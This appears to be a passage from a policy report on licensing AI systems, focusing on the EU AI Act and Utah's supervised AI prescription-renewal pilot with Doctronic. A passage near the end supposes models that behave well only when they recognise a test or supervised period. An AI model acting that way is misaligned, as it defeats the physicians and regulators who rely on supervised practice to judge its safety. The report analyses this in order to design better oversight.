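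The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Article 55 requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. No outside body has to approve a model before release. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show compliance, calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

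The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can demand access to the model. Under Article 93 it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which makes its powers the closest of the five to a licensing board's. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, far more than Illinois can impose.

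President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord on AI on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The auditor is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

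Business Standard notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method, so two companies could both honour it with very different audits. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. The accord leaves open whether its commitments should become law "over time". Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent third-party evaluation.

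## What do the first licensing schemes for AI practitioners require?

The most detailed plans for licensing AI agents to do a particular job come from medicine. They combine a test before release with supervised practice, in which the agent works on real cases while qualified people check its decisions. Two groups of American researchers have proposed such schemes, and since January 2026 Utah has been trying out supervised practice with an AI system that renews prescriptions.

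### Two proposals for licensing medical AI

American doctors take examinations, then treat patients under supervision for years as residents. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (JAMA Internal Medicine, November 2025), Bressman, Shachar and colleagues propose a similar route for generative AI. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel endorse the approach in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (JAMA, April 2026), particularly for systems that carry out tasks without human supervision. The table follows Penn LDI's summary of the first proposal and its interview with Bergman about the second.

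| Stage | Bressman, Shachar and colleagues | Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | A technical test for each defined competence | Scores at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination, plus any relevant board examinations |
| Supervised practice | A "residency" in a nationally accredited centre | A set number of patients in the clinic, with clinicians reviewing cases |
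| Scope of the licence | Named functions, patient groups and degree of autonomy | Defined tasks in one setting, such as taking histories but not prescribing without a clinician |
| Renewal | Updated tests every year, plus reports on clinical performance | Every one or two years, with continuing monitoring |
| Overseer | A federal digital licensing board, with roles for the FDA and state medical boards | A new federal office, funded by developers' fees |

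Bergman's examination standard is higher than the one for people, who only have to pass. If human scores on the three parts correlate at 0.7, only about 31% of candidates would be at or above the median on all three. The standard is also awkward to apply, because the examiners have reported the first part only as a pass or fail since 2022. Even a high mark would be weak evidence about patient care, because such marks were poor predictors of models' accuracy on hospital records, so most of the evidence would have to come from the supervised period.

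One proposal places that period in an accredited centre, which has experts to do the checking, but its patients may differ from those the AI will eventually see. The other places it in the clinic, where the patients are the right ones. Bergman's example, however, is a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its physicians, so someone elsewhere would have to review the cases, probably without seeing the patients.

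A residency screens a human doctor and also teaches her, because she learns from each correction. A supervisor's corrections have no lasting effect on a model with fixed weights, so for the AI the residency is only a longer and more realistic test.

Bressman and colleagues would let each hospital grant an AI narrower privileges than its licence allows, and switch it off if it missed local targets. A licensing board could put a system on probation, demand a repair or revoke its licence, and would keep a public list of disciplined models. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for high-risk functions. Developers would become liable as their systems gained autonomy on lower-risk work, which would discourage them from seeking it too early.

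John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, opposes any AI practising medicine on its own. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that he believes such systems would have to meet the same high standards as people, and that he doesn't think they can. A licensing scheme could test that prediction if its standards measured good care.

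Supporters of licensing also disagree about the role of the states. Bergman wants a federal office, rather than the states, to certify clinical competence. Bressman accepts state experiments as one approach, but wants states to set clear standards rather than let developers set the terms.

### Legal relief in place of a licence

Utah does not license AI systems, but under the Utah Code the state can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" that permits a company to use AI despite a law or rule that might impede it. The first agreement for clinical work was with Doctronic, which offers medical advice through a chatbot and video visits with physicians.

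The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) commits Utah's Division of Professional Licensing not to take action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025 for twelve months, and the state can cancel this permission at any time and for any reason. That makes it work much like a licence, but Doctronic's AI did not have to pass an examination to get it.

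To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The AI checks a national prescription database and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It can then either renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a physician. It may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. It could originally renew about 190 medicines, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

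Doctronic's main evidence beforehand was a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations. Its AI chose the same leading diagnosis as the clinician in 81% of them and a matching treatment plan in 99.2%. The company's founders were among the study's authors, and diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether an old prescription is still suitable. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, describes the evidence from before deployment as limited. Utah was therefore relying almost entirely on supervised practice, which has three phases:

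| Phase | Cases in the signed agreement | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10% of renewals each month |

Accounts of the first threshold differ. The signed agreement and Stanford Law School give it as a number of patients, while JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* gives it as 250 renewals for each class of drug. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, the threshold used to be 250 prescriptions in total, but the state changed it to 250 within each medication group. The page doesn't explain why its unit differs from the agreement's.

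The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, such as heart medicines and eye drops. If the new rule treats each class as a group, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions (250 per group) before every group can leave Phase One. Under the old rule, the AI could have left Phase One for blood thinners after 250 reviews, even if most of them were for allergy tablets.

Even 250 reviews without a dangerous error would leave an upper bound of 1.2% on the rate of dangerous errors, by the 3/n rule. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, the first 250 have only a 22% chance of including one.

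The signed agreement also lists the measures Doctronic must report, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum for any of them. Doctronic still needs the state's approval to move from Phase One to Phase Two, but without minimums, neither the company nor patients can tell in advance what result would lead the state to refuse.

### Results from the first five months

The state published results in May, while the pilot was still in Phase One. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information. The AI sent the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 69% of these referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

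Physicians would have renewed most of the prescriptions, so the 91% agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds. If they would have renewed every prescription that the AI was overly cautious in referring, they favoured renewal in about 74% of all cases, and a program that renewed everything would have agreed with them that often. The AI recommended renewal in 88% of the cases where physicians favoured it (s = 0.88) and 25% of the cases where they didn't (f = 0.25), so s/f is about 3.5.

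A second physician reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information. At least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of the renewals the AI recommended. By that measure s/f rises to nearly 9, but the method favours the AI, because a second opinion could only improve its score. If second physicians had also checked the renewals that the first ones approved, and had questioned 5% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 86% of the AI's recommendations.

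Physicians disagree with one another, so no system could agree with all of them. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, some of the 9% is ordinary disagreement between doctors.

Fierce Healthcare points out that the sample was small. If it included 100 recommended renewals, the 95% confidence interval for the 91% would run from about 84% to 95%. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and the company gains if the AI advances to the next phase. This could have influenced their judgments even if they were honest. A physician who sees the AI's recommendation before deciding may also be inclined to agree with it.

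The physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the reviewer might approve the renewal for the same reason the AI did, and both would be wrong. Reviewers could check for this by phoning a random sample of patients and taking their histories again.

An earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, covers roughly the first three months. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and its physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at most. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the service benefited patients.

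The same page mentions a red-team report, in which outsiders tried to make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities. The office replied that the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely and that the system cannot dispense controlled drugs. That is reassuring for honest patients, but less so for people who lie to get more of a medicine. Reviewing a few hundred ordinary renewals is unlikely to show how the AI handles such people, so red-teaming is still necessary even when physicians check every case.

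### The medical board's objection

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the request. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, because a dose may need adjusting or a new medicine may interact with the old one. Without a new decision, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

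The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials explained that medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They invited the board to examine the data and future proposals, but noted that the board's role is advisory. Their response gave a good reason not to suspend Phase One, but did much less to address the board's concern about later phases, when renewals will reach patients before a physician reviews them.

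Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepted part of the criticism in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The database that Doctronic's AI consults shows which medicines a patient has received, but not laboratory results, blood pressure or doctors' notes. The office acknowledged that the missing information matters most for long-term illnesses, the kind the pilot covers.

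The office still recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and ask those who refuse why. Many existing services renew prescriptions without full records, and Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without a prescriber's approval. About 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude people the service might help most. The comparison with current practice is reasonable, although the office noted that a pharmacist may know the patient and speak to them in person.

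The office also argued that the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list in the signed agreement includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the same memorandum lists kidney tests as relevant.

The memorandum proposed stricter rules for some other medicines. Before renewing a blood thinner, for example, the AI would have to ask about unusual bruising and planned surgery, and refer the case to a physician if any answer was worrying. The state has since removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used for headaches.

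The American College of Physicians (2026) was also uneasy, and wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes major changes to a tool after its adoption with less scrutiny than at the start.

Mello also found it unclear how far Doctronic would be accountable for injuries. The company claimed in its terms of service that it could not be held liable for malpractice, and it capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The office says in its October FAQ that companies in the programme must carry malpractice cover or insure themselves, and may not broadly disclaim liability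 for medical harm.

The arrangement for physicians still has a weakness. Each renewal carries a licensed physician's name, and according to the FAQ, physicians' licensing standards are unchanged. But under the signed agreement, the state will not discipline a physician who was only the named prescriber on a renewal, though patients can still sue. In Phase Three, most renewals could carry the name of a physician who had never seen them and whose licence was not at stake, so the licence would no longer work as a bond.

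### The pilots announced in October 2026

Utah announced three more pilots on 5 October. August AI will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults, much as Doctronic does. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Expect Fitness will use questionnaires to assign diagnosis codes to women with pelvic floor problems and draft exercise plans, which physical therapists will review at first. Nolla Health's AI goes further than the renewal systems by diagnosing mild to moderate acne from a face scan and medical history, then prescribing a new treatment.

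The state also signed agreements with two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, which will test AI tools and report their findings. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), Intermountain's chief strategy officer forecasts that up to 40% of today's providers will have retired by 2035. If he is right, a scheme that has doctors check every case can't fill the gap they leave, so there will be pressure to reduce the checking.

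Nolla's AI may prescribe only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. HealthDay reports that a physician will review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, and will review those for the next 400 patients weekly, after they go out. From then on, a physician will check at least 10% each month. According to the state's FAQ, the first stage requires two independent physicians rather than one.

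The rules in the FAQ for this newer kind of pilot include pass marks, unlike the agreement with Doctronic. Physicians must agree with the AI in at least 95% of cases, and the AI must never miss a "hard stop", such as pregnancy. On Doctronic's early figures, its AI would have failed the 95% mark if only the first physician's judgement counted (91%) and passed if approval by either physician was enough (97%). A pass mark is therefore of little use until the state also specifies how to count agreement.

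With a clear definition, 100 reviews can separate good systems from mediocre ones fairly well. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% has a 92% chance of scoring at least 95 out of 100, while one with a rate of 90% has about a 6% chance. That gives an s/f of about 16, far higher than for any method in the research on hiring. But 100 reviews are even less likely than Doctronic's 250 to include a rare dangerous error.

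The state appears to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic. Nolla met the medical licensing board before its launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Having the board choose the physician removes one of the conflicts of interest found in Gujarat, where plants picked their own auditors. Severe adverse events must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and any such event returns the system to full physician review. State-approved outside evaluators will also examine new proposals.

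The state has also begun an independent review of Doctronic's data, but the state's October FAQ gives no results. Doctronic's twelve months ended in late October. According to the FAQ, renewal is not automatic, and the office decides whether to continue. The review would be most useful if the office had the results before making that decision.

### Certificates for a level of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), propose an alternative to the medical licensing model, in which certificates state how independently an agent may act, whatever its field. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. From lowest to highest, the user is an operator who directs the work, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver, or an observer who can only watch the work and stop it.

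An autonomy certificate would set the highest level of autonomy allowed for a particular agent in a particular environment. Doctronic's phases follow a similar progression, with the company's physician in the user's role. The physician is an approver in Phase One and little more than an observer in Phase Three.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice that is separate from capability. A very capable bookkeeping agent could be required to ask before every payment, and a much weaker one could safely sort receipts alone. The researchers suggest testing how much human involvement an agent needs to reach a given level of accuracy. A client would learn more from this than from a single score, because it would also indicate how much supervision to pay for.

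Utah limits an AI's tasks as well as its autonomy. Each agreement covers one company, one product and a defined set of jobs. A doctor's licence is much broader, but a narrow certificate suits an AI better because nobody can assume that the AI will recognise when a case is beyond its ability. A certificate for renewing blood pressure tablets requires evidence only about those renewals, and granting it by mistake affects fewer patients.

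Autonomy limits can also fail, because approval can become a formality. If a physician approves 97 renewals out of 100, she may stop reading them carefully. The agent would then nominally operate at the approver level but in practice work alone. A certifier could measure this by inserting a few recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many she catches. If reviewers catch only half of the dangerous renewals, finding none in 250 reviews gives an upper bound of 2.4% on the true rate, instead of 1.2%.

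### What supervised practice adds to a test

Supervised practice deals best with the gap between test questions and real work, because the patients are real, describe their illnesses badly, and come in the same mix that the service will see. It can therefore show whether an AI asks patients the right questions, as long as someone checks what the AI left out.

A supervised period also reduces the problem of models that behave well only when they recognise a test, because the work is real. But an AI could still learn that it is in its supervised period, for instance if its instructions mention that a physician will approve each renewal. The safest design would give the AI the same instructions and tools in every phase.

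Physicians can then continue random checks on cases that the AI cannot identify in advance. If the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and acts improperly in ten, a random 10% sample has about a 65% chance each month of including at least one of those ten. A reviewer who could recognise the fault would therefore probably find it within two months.

Rarer faults take much longer to find. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous and the AI handles 2,000 a month, a 10% sample will include a dangerous one about every five months. By then, around ten patients will have received a dangerous renewal. The state could instead check a larger share of renewals for blood thinners and a smaller share for allergy tablets, which would find more of the serious errors without taking more of physicians' time.

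Some harm also takes longer to appear than the supervised period lasts. Utah bases its thresholds on the number of cases rather than on time. If Doctronic's AI handled 100 new patients a day, it would finish the 1,000 patients of Phase Two in ten days, before a 30-day supply ran out. Physicians would have reviewed every decision without knowing how any of the patients had fared. A minimum period of several months would fix this fairly easily.

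The AI can still change after its supervised practice. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the signed agreement, includes regular updates and training on clinical outcomes. Adam Oskowitz, one of its founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might well help patients whose cases the AI had referred unnecessarily, but the 91% agreement rate with physicians would no longer apply to the new version. The signed agreement does not require an updated system to return to Phase One.
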